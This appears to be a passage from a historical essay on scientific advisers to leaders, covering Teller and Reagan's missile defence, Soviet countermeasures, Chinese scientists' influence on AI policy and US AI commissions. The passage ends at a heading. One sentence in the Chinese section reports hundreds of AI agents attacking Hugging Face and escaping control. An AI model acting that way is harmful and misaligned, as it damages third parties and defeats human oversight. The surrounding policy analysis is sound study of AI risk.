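In 1982 Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was promoting a new kind of nuclear weapon. Every laser needs energy to excite the material that produces its beam. An X-ray laser gets that energy from a nuclear bomb, whose radiation excites thin rods that emit X-rays just before the explosion destroys them. Its supporters hoped to use the beam against missiles in flight. One weapons designer compared the difference between an ordinary bomb and a directed one to the difference between lighting a pile of gunpowder and firing a rifle, according to Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*

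Teller wrote to Reagan on 23 July 1982 that beam weapons in space could also attack the ground, where they would "comprehensively devastate both civilian and military equipment" over large areas. He met Reagan that autumn.

George Keyworth, a Los Alamos physicist who was Reagan's science adviser, arranged an appointment for Teller. He recalled in a July interview (Rhodes, 1983, *George Keyworth*) that Teller had come mainly to discuss the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons, and had then raised the technical options for defence. A White House briefing paper held by the Reagan Library, written about one of Teller's meetings, gives another reason, which is that some of his colleagues wanted him to pass on their doubts about how fast missile defence might move. They thought no proven technology deserved massive funds, though Teller made an exception for X-ray lasers. Reagan's staff therefore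 knew that supporters of missile defence disagreed about whether it was ready.

### The passage in the speech

On 11 February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Reagan that new technologies for missile defence deserved serious investment. He was enthusiastic and ordered a few members of his National Security Council staff to prepare an announcement in secret. Gil Rye, an Air Force colonel on that staff, recalled in SpaceNews that Reagan feared a leak would let opponents inside and outside the administration stop the plan. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Reagan avoided the normal channels because he expected the government's experts to reject it.

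Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, showed Keyworth the text of the speech on 19 March, four days before Reagan gave it. By Rye's account, McFarlane asked Keyworth to help win over scientists, especially Teller, but did not ask him whether the idea would work. Keyworth agreed to help. The White House invited several scientists to dinner on the night of the broadcast. The secretaries of state and defense also learned of the plan only in the last few days, and their objections were mainly about procedure, such as whether to warn allies.

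Reagan told viewers that he had consulted his advisers carefully, including the Joint Chiefs. In February the Chiefs had recommended more work on defence, but according to the Los Angeles Times nobody asked them about the speech. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) notes that about 80% of the speech was about rearmament. The new programme came at the end.

Reagan received some technical advice before he announced his goal. Early in 1983 a task force appointed by Keyworth, which included Teller, told him that the idea seemed technically feasible, according to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*. But he asked specialists to work out the means only after the announcement. In July they were still arguing about which devices to develop, and their report was not due until October. Johnson's advisers, by contrast, had completed three panel reviews of missile defence before he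 met them in January 1967.

Keyworth told Rhodes that he had criticised many earlier missile defences and would probably have been much more negative four years earlier. He thought that better computers had helped, and that a laser could now stay on the ground and reflect its beam off a mirror in orbit. Short-wavelength lasers would also need smaller mirrors. A mirror would have to be about 5 metres across to focus visible light with a wavelength of half a micrometre on a spot about 70 centimetres wide from 3,000 kilometres away, and about 50 metres across for infrared light with ten times the wavelength.

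He had objected to earlier designs mainly because large machines in orbit follow predictable paths and are easy to attack. Moving the laser to the ground solved only part of this problem, since an attacker could still destroy the mirror.

### Whether Teller persuaded Reagan

Reagan wanted missile defence before Teller wrote to him. Rye recalled that Reagan visited the headquarters of North American air defence in 1979 and was astonished to learn that the country had virtually no protection against missiles. In 1981 Reagan signed a directive that included a "vigorous research and development program" on missile defence, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He also discussed the idea with Keyworth that year.

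Keyworth insisted that no adviser had persuaded Reagan to give the speech. As a serving official he had a reason to credit the president, but the earlier directive supports his account of where the idea came from. Keyworth said Reagan asked people he trusted whether there were reasonable technical options but did not ask for the details, and Herken titled his chapter on the programme's origins "The President Doesn't Care about Wavelengths".

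Others give Teller a larger role. Replying to Hall in *The Whistle Blower*, the journalist Robert Scheer argued that the X-ray laser was the basis of Reagan's hope for a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Teller's news of breakthroughs had excited the president. This could explain why Reagan moved from funding research to promising a new strategy.

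Scheer's claim goes too far, because the Joint Chiefs had also encouraged Reagan, and in July Keyworth still thought it was too early to choose a device. An X-ray laser was an awkward basis for the plan because it needed a nuclear explosion. Teller probably strengthened Reagan's confidence in an idea he already liked. In December 1983, Physics Today similarly described Reagan as acting largely on his own with "some prompting" from Teller.

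If Calvert is right about biased advice, Reagan should not have drawn much confidence from Teller's support. Teller had championed ambitious nuclear weapons for more than 30 years, so his endorsement was predictable. A warning from him, or a review by scientists with no attachment to the weapons laboratories, would have been more informative. But Nixon had abolished PSAC ten years earlier, and Reagan had not asked anyone outside the small group around him to check the text.

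### The physicists' check

Teller still had access to Reagan after the speech. In June 1985 he was due to meet the president, supposedly alone, and Keyworth wrote to the White House chief of staff to explain what Teller would probably discuss. Keyworth (1985), in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, described two other lasers from the Livermore laboratory as breakthroughs that could allow a demonstration of SDI's feasibility by 1988 or 1989.

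The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, asked a panel to examine laser and particle-beam weapons. In 1987 the panel reported that even intensive research would take a decade or more to show whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. The panel showed that nobody could have known in 1983 that the weapons would work, though it did not prove them impossible.

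Teller complained that the society had refused to publish, alongside the report, objections from people working on SDI. Nicolaas Bloembergen, one of the panel's two chairmen, quoted the complaint in *Letters*. Later events supported the panel. Westwick notes that by the end of the 1980s American officials recognised that beam weapons were far from ready, and SDI had turned to small rocket interceptors called "brilliant pebbles". The programme shrank further after the Cold War. Reagan's decision changed the direction of American research for years but did not produce the shield he described.

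### Velikhov and the cheap answer

Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, travelled to London with Gorbachev in 1984 and later advised him on arms control. Soon after Reagan's speech, the Soviet government's Military Industrial Commission had appointed Velikhov to lead a study of beam weapons by scientists, officers and defence industry representatives. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses Soviet documents and interviews to show that the group thought even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had ended one programme to destroy warheads with lasers in 1978 because the lasers were not good enough.

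Velikhov also organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which published studies of SDI and exchanged ideas with American scientists. He told Physics Today that he wanted to learn about arms control and to argue against missile defence in Washington, with American scientists as intermediaries. In the 1960s, Americans had used Pugwash meetings to argue against Soviet missile defence.

Soviet scientists quickly pointed out ways to defeat SDI without matching it. One was to use decoys, as American critics of missile defence had suggested in the 1960s. They also proposed two changes to the missiles themselves:

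- **Shorter engine burn.** A rocket is easiest to attack while its engine is firing. If each laser needs five seconds per missile, it can attack 60 during a 300-second burn but only 20 during a 100-second burn, so the defender needs three times as many lasers.
- **Rotation.** A spinning missile spreads a laser's heat around its body. If the beam covers the full width of the missile, steady rotation cuts the average heating of any one strip to about a third of what it would be if that strip faced the laser throughout.

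Soviet engineers later studied replacing the single second stage of some missiles with several smaller ones. The largest missile would have had eight, so it would have become eight targets early in its flight. The engineers calculated that this would greatly improve the missile's chances of getting through a missile defense without significantly reducing the weight it could carry.

These arguments did not persuade the government at first. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, it approved two huge research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. It did not commit to deploying anything, but it wanted the technology available by 1995. Podvig says political and military leaders who worried about a new arms race had no alternative to offer. Even the sceptical studies had called for more research, which may have helped the ministries argue for money.

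### Why a weak shield still frightened Moscow

Westwick argues that scepticism about SDI was also not enough because many Soviet officials feared that lasers in orbit would be used against targets on the ground. Countermeasures that protected missiles from a laser would not protect a command centre or a city from a sudden attack. In June 1985 Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI would produce a new offensive weapon that could strike almost instantly.

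Some of this advice came from scientists who otherwise played down SDI. A group led by Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space research institute, and the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin warned in 1983 that the Americans could use a space-based system in a first strike. Its published report devoted a chapter to attacks on ground targets. The group may have weakened its own case for a cheap response, since a reader could conclude that SDI was dangerous as a weapon even if it defended poorly against missiles.

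The fear had some technical basis. In 1985 the American analysts Albert Latter, whose work on large cavities had complicated the 1959 test-ban talks, and Ernest Martinelli calculated that a Soviet laser system strong enough for missile defence could burn American cities in minutes. American physicists who advised the State Department in March 1986 agreed that attacks from space were possible, but thought they made little sense for a country with nuclear weapons. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Reagan made much the same argument to Gorbachev, who had already told him that neither side could rely on assurances about intentions.

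### The test moratorium and the seismic stations

Soviet scientists had a clearer success on nuclear testing. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. Two months later, at a celebration of Niels Bohr's centenary, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an outside group could verify the halt.

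The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, agreed to support the project. Its physicist Thomas Cochran worked with American seismologists, who met their Soviet counterparts in Moscow in May 1986. In July they set up the first of three monitoring stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

After resisting inspectors for decades, the Soviet Union had admitted foreign scientists without getting anything from the American government in return. The evidence for Velikhov's influence is better for this decision than for the moratorium, because he suggested the inspections and von Hippel took part in what followed. As a participant, von Hippel may overrate the project's importance, but the stations existed and were a clear break with earlier Soviet policy.

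The Soviet Union ended its moratorium in February 1987 and resumed testing. But the stations gave supporters of a test ban in Congress a strong argument. In 1992 Congress imposed an American moratorium on testing, conditional on restraint by other countries. Velikhov had helped change American policy through legislators over whom he had no authority, although by then the end of the Cold War had made a moratorium much easier to support.

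### Dropping the link to SDI

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would limit SDI. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Two days later, on 14 October 1986, the Soviet leadership asked the military and defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. The resulting plans mostly used proven technology and were relatively cheap. They included attacks on American satellites as well as better missiles. Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missile forces while SDI continued.

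The Soviet government was also moving away from the response it had approved in 1985. Engineers had rushed to prepare a large test spacecraft for a future laser weapon, but in February 1987 officials cancelled experiments that might look like weapons tests. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

That February the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke at a disarmament forum in Moscow with Gorbachev present. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The authorities later sent him into internal exile for his political activities, and he had returned only weeks before the forum. He argued that the program would not stop a well-armed opponent, so the Soviet Union should agree to cuts in long-range missiles without waiting for the Americans to limit SDI.

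A few weeks later Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington that December. When Reagan said he intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

Westwick rejects the view that Sakharov was decisive, despite the timing. Sakharov had not worked on nuclear weapons since 1968, and Gorbachev had already wondered in March 1986 whether his government was too afraid of SDI. Gorbachev's decision was also narrower than Sakharov's proposal, because Gorbachev kept the link between SDI and long-range missile cuts. In May 1988 he was still warning that SDI could lead to attacks from space. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave up the link to long-range missile cuts only in 1989.

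Velikhov had made the technical argument for years, so Sakharov's speech contained little new to Gorbachev. Its value was probably political, because a famous critic of the Soviet government, with no loyalty to its defence ministries, was publicly endorsing a compromise with the United States.

The countermeasure plans also do not fully explain Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to drop the link between SDI and intermediate-range missiles, because the government's Defence Council did not receive the plans until July. Soviet leaders may have known enough by February to expect countermeasures to be cheap, but the finished plans better explain their later confidence.

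### Why a few scientists mattered

Matthew Evangelista argues in *The paradox of state strength* (1995) that the structure of the Soviet state helps explain the influence of Velikhov and his foreign contacts. Soviet officials could keep most outsiders and ideas away from the leadership. In 1960 even the president of the Academy of Sciences had to ask the Communist Party's Central Committee about sending a delegation to a Pugwash meeting. But an adviser who reached the leader did not need to persuade a parliament, and the leader could act quickly on advice he accepted.

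After 1989, political reforms made it easier for supporters of disarmament to campaign but harder for them to get their policies carried out, which Evangelista calls a paradox. A policy that depends on one leader's approval should also be easy to reverse, since that leader can change his mind or be replaced. Some Western observers feared such a reversal. Evangelista's *Economic Reform and Military Technology in Soviet Security Policy* describes their suspicion that Gorbachev wanted only a "breathing space" before the Soviet Union resumed the competition.

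This explanation fits the seismic stations well, because Gorbachev's government approved them within months. It fits the decisions of 1985 less well, because the ministries got their programmes even though Velikhov had access and a sound technical case. Centralised power helped him only when the leader was willing to overrule the ministries, and Gorbachev could do that more easily after he replaced much of the Defence Ministry's leadership in 1987.

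Reagan's speech complicates the contrast between the United States and the Soviet Union. He had to get money from Congress, but he announced a new strategy within six weeks of meeting the Joint Chiefs and kept most of his government out of the discussion. A president can therefore give a few advisers the kind of access that Evangelista associates with centralised states, at least until others have to fund the policy or carry it out.

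### The economic explanation

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, doubt that new ideas had much independent effect. They argue that Soviet economic decline was more severe than earlier scholars had assumed, and that changes in how companies organised production across borders made isolation from the West more costly. In their view, these pressures gave any Soviet leader reasons to retreat from the Cold War and made ideas that justified retreat more attractive. If they are right, Gorbachev listened to Velikhov largely because the Soviet Union needed a cheaper policy.

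They propose looking at conservative officials, who faced the same economic problems but resisted the new ideas. If those officials also accepted the need to retreat, the reformers' ideas are less needed to explain it. This is a fair test of the broad change in Soviet policy, but a poorer test of particular decisions. A conservative general could have accepted spending cuts because money was short and still refused to let American seismologists into Kazakhstan.

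Rye claims that the cost of matching SDI traumatised Soviet leaders and pushed them toward reform. But Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response added substantially to the burden on the Soviet economy. Ministries had put many old projects into the 1985 programmes under new names, and most of the projects never got beyond paper research. Shifting military money to civilian needs did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

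Podvig's findings are consistent with Brooks and Wohlforth's argument, because the Soviet economy could have been in serious trouble without SDI being the cause. Economic strain explains why Gorbachev would want to avoid another arms race, but he also needed to know whether a cheaper response would be safe. Velikhov's commission had given the government a reason to think it would be as early as 1983. The engineers who worked out the countermeasures might eventually have reached the same conclusion, but their ministries had first asked for money to match the Americans.

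## Chinese scientists and party leaders, from the bomb to AI

Reagan's missile defence programme also worried scientists in China. In March 1986 four of them wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, asking for a national effort in advanced technology, and he agreed. Chinese scientists have since advised the Communist Party on AI, and a few have lectured its top leaders. Outsiders can usually find out who gave a lecture, but they rarely learn what the leaders planned beforehand or whether the lecture changed their plans.

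Chinese accounts of scientists' service to the state often start with Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who worked in the United States until officials there accused him of communist ties. He returned to China in the 1950s and helped lead its missile programme. His career suggests that China's leaders would entrust a weapon to a scientist who had worked in America. It is weaker evidence that he changed their policy, because they already wanted missiles.

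### The letter to Deng Xiaoping

The 1986 letter is a better test of influence. According to China Daily, Chinese space specialists had already held a symposium in Hebei province on the future of their industry, as the United States pursued SDI. Ren Xinmin, one of the most influential among them, argued that China must have a space station and warned that the gap with other space powers would widen if the authorities did not start soon.

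The four scientists who then wrote to Deng were Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun. Wang Ganchang was a nuclear physicist who had worked on China's atomic bomb. They urged Deng to speed up the country's high-technology research, and he personally approved what became the 863 Programme, according to *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The programme is named after the date of the letter, March 1986. CERNET's *High and New Technology* (2001) dates the programme's first steps to the same month, so Deng took a few weeks at most to approve it.

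The programme was broader than SDI. It covered biology, space, information, lasers, automation, energy, new materials and ocean technology, according to CERNET, China's education and research network, which calls it the country's first longer-term plan to combine military and civilian production. Velikhov had found that the Soviet Union could answer SDI with cheap countermeasures, but the Chinese scientists were worried about a general advance in foreign technology, which countermeasures could not stop.

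Einstein's letter of 1939 led only to a small committee, and two years passed before the American effort grew. Deng was readier to act than Roosevelt had been. In 1985 the party's Central Committee had issued a decision on reforming the management of science, and the premier, Zhao Ziyang, was urging scientists to apply their research to economic development. The Chinese scientists' letter therefore offered Deng a way to carry out a policy he already had. Its breadth probably helped too, because a plan covering so many fields offered something to many institutes and did not require the armed forces to give anything up. And, as Evangelista observed of the Soviet Union, an adviser who won over the leader of such a state did not also have to persuade a parliament.

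The usual story may make the decision look simpler than it was. It comes largely from the ministry responsible for the programme, which praises Deng's "strategic vision and resolution" and has little reason to dwell on any officials who opposed the letter or were already preparing something similar. The programme did last, running through three successive five-year plans. Zheng Nanning, a chief scientist for its work on information science, later lectured the party's leaders on AI.

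### Pan Yunhe and the 2017 AI plan

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals up to 2030. The *Full Translation* by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, describes the plan as a design for the country's whole approach to AI.

Pan Yunhe, a specialist in computer-aided design, has the strongest claim of any scientist to have influenced the 2017 plan. He was president of Zhejiang University and then, until 2014, executive vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national academy that also carries out policy studies. According to an author's note on Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller's website, Pan proposed and led a study called "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China". The note also credits him with a "pivotal role" in drafting the plan and with pressing the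 government to add AI to its list of major research projects for 2030.

Authors or their publishers usually write such notes, so this one is probably close to Pan's own view of his influence. Wu, Lu and colleagues give it some support in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, where they thank the academy's "strategic consulting" project on AI 2.0, but Pan is one of the co-authors. It is reasonably clear that the academy studied AI for the government and that Pan led the work, but much less clear how much of the plan came from the study. To find out, a historian would need the academy's report and the State Council's early drafts, and would have to check whether the ministries were already writing a plan when Pan made his proposal.

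Pan may not have needed access to Xi Jinping, who had led the party since 2012. Like Tizard, he worked through an official body, and such bodies can send proposals to the people who draft policy without first persuading the leader.

The government then asked Pan to advise on carrying out the plan. At a meeting on 15 November 2017, Wang Zhigang, who was about to become science minister, announced a 27-member advisory committee headed by Pan. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 17 of the members, including Pan, belonged to the national academies of science and engineering. The committee was to advise on "major deployments". It began four months after the plan came out, so it could influence how the government spent the money but not whether China had a plan. Haas expected experts to keep their influence by taking official posts of this kind.

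### Two lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the party, regularly holds study sessions of about two hours. An academic usually gives a lecture, and the general secretary closes with remarks. Two of these sessions have been about AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University and a member of Pan's committee, lectured at the first in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second on 25 April 2025.

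According to an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, party officials choose a lecturer and work with that person until the lecture suits the leader's priorities. The lecturer may rehearse up to three times, and a professor who spoke about historical materialism in 2013 said he had prepared for more than three months. The lectures are mostly meant to spread the leader's views among senior officials, so the writer thinks the party picks lecturers to tell Xi what he expects to hear.

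After Zheng's lecture, Xi said that China should rely on itself, concentrate on applications and use its ability to mobilise the whole nation, according to CSET's translation of the official report. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025) reports that Xi also called for progress on high-end chips and basic software. ChinaTalk compared these remarks with those he made in 2018. Both times he worried that China was weak in basic research and took confidence from its large market and plentiful data, but in 2025 he gave applications a much more prominent place. He also called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and suggested systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies.

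Zheng had held similar views for years. By 2016 he was arguing that China should pursue basic research and applications together, and he has called AI a double-edged sword. The party could have chosen him for those views, much as American presidents chose scientists who opposed missile defence, so his agreement with Xi is not evidence that he persuaded Xi. The release of impressive models by the Chinese company DeepSeek in late 2024 and early 2025 is also a simpler explanation for the session's timing than an adviser's request. Three months of preparation starting in January would have led to a session in April.

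Study sessions can still affect policy. The industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain, the technology behind digital currencies, quoted a 2019 session. This is evidence that ministries follow Xi, but it doesn't show that the lecturers influence him. Any influence the lecturers have may be greater over the officials who spend months reviewing their drafts, some of whom presumably also write for the leadership. Outsiders cannot check this. According to the official report, Zheng "put forth suggestions for work", but the party did not publish his lecture, and DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the fullest public account of each session is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency.

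One text for senior officials that did become public appears in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Its introduction lists the United States, Japan, Germany and other countries that already have national AI strategies. Officials who first learn about AI this way are likely to see it as a contest between states before they consider any particular policy.

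### The scientists who warn of severe risks

Several well-known Chinese scientists want their government to prepare for AI that could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is one of the main Chinese participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Xi Jinping has written him a personal letter of high praise. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019, on emergency management.

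Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have also warned of severe risks. Their public statements are evidence of their views, but not evidence that Xi or his staff have heard those views from them. Xue's access is easier to establish, although his latest lecture to the Politburo was six years before Zheng's and on a different subject. Xi's letter to Yao shows respect, which Yao had earned by training many of China's computer scientists, so it need not reflect Xi's views on AI risk.

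ChinaTalk looked for these scientists' influence in Xi's wording. Xue was lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits when one of them reduces the danger. Xue and others used the same idea in a statement from a meeting of the International Dialogues in Venice. In April 2025 Xi said AI could be an "international public good". He seems to have borrowed the phrase and changed its meaning, because he was talking about sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries rather than protecting everyone from its risks. If the phrase did come from Xue, the party used it to promote Chinese technology abroad.

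Xi's call for early warning is closer to what the scientists wanted. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a body set up to deal with foreign AI safety institutes, had circulated documents at a summit in Paris that February. One of its aims was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". ChinaTalk concludes that Yao and Xue's thinking has reached the top of the party. That is plausible, but officials could have applied warning systems and emergency response to AI without help from either man, since both are part of ordinary disaster planning. The association needed official approval, so its documents may equally have followed the leadership's thinking.

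Gao Wen's career makes it harder to dismiss the concern about AI's dangers as being for show. He co-wrote a 2021 paper on technical ways to reduce the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, and he directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has ties to the military. Neither of the two people who have briefed the Politburo on AI doubts that it is dangerous.

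Similar language became more common in 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), China's cyberspace regulator publicly warned about "extreme AI loss of control risks" shortly before the talks. On 23 October, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said that AI must remain under human control, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

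By then officials could see without advice from Yao or Xue that AI agents could escape control. In July hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face, and the regulator's warning came after investigators published their findings. The warning was also useful in bargaining. In the same week a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on the most advanced models apply equally to both countries. China also joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, which discourage new rules written specifically for AI, though a government that put loss of control first would have had reason to refuse.

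The scientists would have a stronger claim to influence if China made a sacrifice to reduce the risk. ChinaTalk observed in 2025 that the party had made little visible progress on the system of AI safety supervision it promised in July 2024. A year later, Chinese authorities were considering a more substantial change, limiting foreign access to the country's most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report. They were worried about hacking after the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Such limits would hurt Chinese companies that had won users abroad by letting anyone download their models. But a security ministry could want the limits for its own reasons, so adopting them would not prove that the scientists had prevailed.

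### Self-reliance and adoption

The case for making chips at home and spreading AI through the economy has had a clearer effect on policy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, described the country's approach in *China's Path to Artificial Intelligence Development*, an article in the magazine *Caixin Weekly*. According to a summary of the article (Gong, 2024), the 2017 plan aims to integrate AI closely with the "real economy", which includes manufacturing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers see AI as a tool for many industries and are not trying to build AGI. As evidence, Chan (2026) cites the government's "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes AI in factories, hospitals and schools, and a $138 billion national investment fund whose main targets include robotics.

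Chan's explanation gives the advisers a modest role. Chinese companies have less money and computing power than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, more than four times Alibaba's yearly average. China therefore has good reason to make models cheap and put them to use, whoever is advising it. Ministries that run industrial policy also stood to gain budgets and projects from this approach, so few had reason to object.

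The American government may have done more than any Chinese scientist to persuade Beijing that China should make its own chips. China already had ambitious plans for the industry in 2014, but Chan argues that American restrictions on Huawei and later export controls made self-sufficiency a much higher priority. The American company Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips took 41% of it in 2025. The newsletter Sinocism read Xi's remarks of April 2025 as more bad news for Nvidia, and that reading seems to have been right. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

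China's AI advisers do not seem to form rival camps, as Oppenheimer's and Teller's supporters did. Gao and Zheng have both urged progress while warning of danger, and Xi did both in one speech. If Chan is right that the government is not racing toward AGI, then warnings about AGI are easy to accept, because heeding them means giving up something the government does not greatly want. Nixon's government was in a similar position when Meselson advised it against biological weapons. The warnings would meet more resistance if party leaders came to see AGI as the main goal. ChinaTalk thinks the evidence on whether they see it that way is ambiguous, because Xi set no goal of building AGI but did want national planning of computing resources, which an attempt to build it would require.

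### Who prepares the talks with Washington

In July 2026 Chinese authorities were still deciding which ministries would take part in AI talks with the United States. One person familiar with the plans told Reuters that Beijing wanted technical discussions more than political ones, which might have given scientists a large role. By early September the likely leaders were two vice premiers, He Lifeng and Ding Xuexiang. He Lifeng was Bessent's counterpart in trade negotiations. Ding, a confidant of Xi who sits on the Politburo's Standing Committee, coordinates policy on technology, AI and chips. The science minister, Yin Hejun, was also a possible participant.

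China's commerce ministry announced that He Lifeng and Bessent would lead an AI dialogue within the existing trade talks and had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This makes the trade team a gatekeeper for advice about the talks, even though Ding is in charge of AI policy at home. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devoted one sentence to AI after describing the trade discussions in New York. Neither report named a scientist on the Chinese side. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) then reported that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and meet again in November.

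The negotiators soon needed technical help. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster quoted them on their plans for the November session. They wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly and in how much detail. He Lifeng's trade experience would not help him define a loss of control, so someone with technical knowledge must have helped to draft these questions or will have to help answer them. That could be Xue's colleagues, engineers at the cyberspace regulator or company researchers, but the published accounts do not show which.

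The foreigners who have had a hearing are better documented. Reuters named Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, as a go-between who sounded out Chinese officials on American proposals. He also co-chairs one of the unofficial expert dialogues between the two countries. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that governments sometimes use such dialogues to try out ideas before raising them formally. Chinese scientists who attend could likewise carry ideas to their own officials.

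On 13 October Ding discussed AI development and governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, chaired by Apple's Tim Cook. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding welcomed the members' support for a new international AI organisation that China is promoting, and their part in developing it. The members, many of them executives of foreign companies, said they remained committed to the Chinese market.

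In November officials prepared the second session within the trade talks and scheduled it for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Wang Yi had used almost the same words in October. This wording was evidently the government's agreed position by the time Xi met Trump, so it is harder to trace to any one adviser.

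## American AI advisers and the turn to export controls, 2016 to 2024

The American controls that made chips a higher priority for China came largely from specialists who had argued for such measures before joining President Joe Biden's administration. They worked for Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and their main achievement was the rules that the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022. Biden's official panel of science advisers, PCAST, was working on a different question at the time.

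### The commission on AI

Under Barack Obama, a working group of industry leaders, researchers and former officials studied the chip industry's competitiveness and security in PCAST's *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*. Congress then took up AI itself as a security question, creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a defence act that President Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The commission was to report within six months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018). It lasted three years and produced five reports.

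Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15 members. Introducing the final report in March 2021, Schmidt and Work, in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warned that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China an AI peer in many areas and said that America had to win the competition. Their main recommendations were:

- **Leadership.** The president should create a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House.
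- **Staff.** A Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve should train technologists for government.
- **Manufacturing.** The government should spend perhaps $35 billion on making chips at home, because a single plant 110 miles from China produced most of the advanced ones.
- **Research.** Federal spending on AI research should double every year until it reached $32 billion, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).
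- **Export controls.** The United States and its allies should normally refuse to license advanced chipmaking tools for China, and should keep its chip industry two generations behind. Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions* notes that regulators had long followed the two-generation rule in practice.

The commissioners did not want to cut China off altogether. They thought severing ties could hurt Americans, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

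The commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence act for 2021, ExecutiveGov reported. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, put the total at over 190 laws in one year, which seems far too many. Some of the recommendations in the act were modest, such as testing recruits' computational thinking and training personnel departments to find AI talent.

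The commission's larger proposals had mixed results. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, more than the $35 billion the commission had asked for. But that request overlapped with other chip measures worth $37 billion, so the commission can claim only part of the credit. Research spending fell far short of the commission's target. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, report that non-defence spending was meant to reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026 but came to about a tenth of that. If spending had doubled every year to reach $32 billion on time, it would have reached $4 billion in 2023, so actual spending was about three years behind.

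### The case for controlling chips

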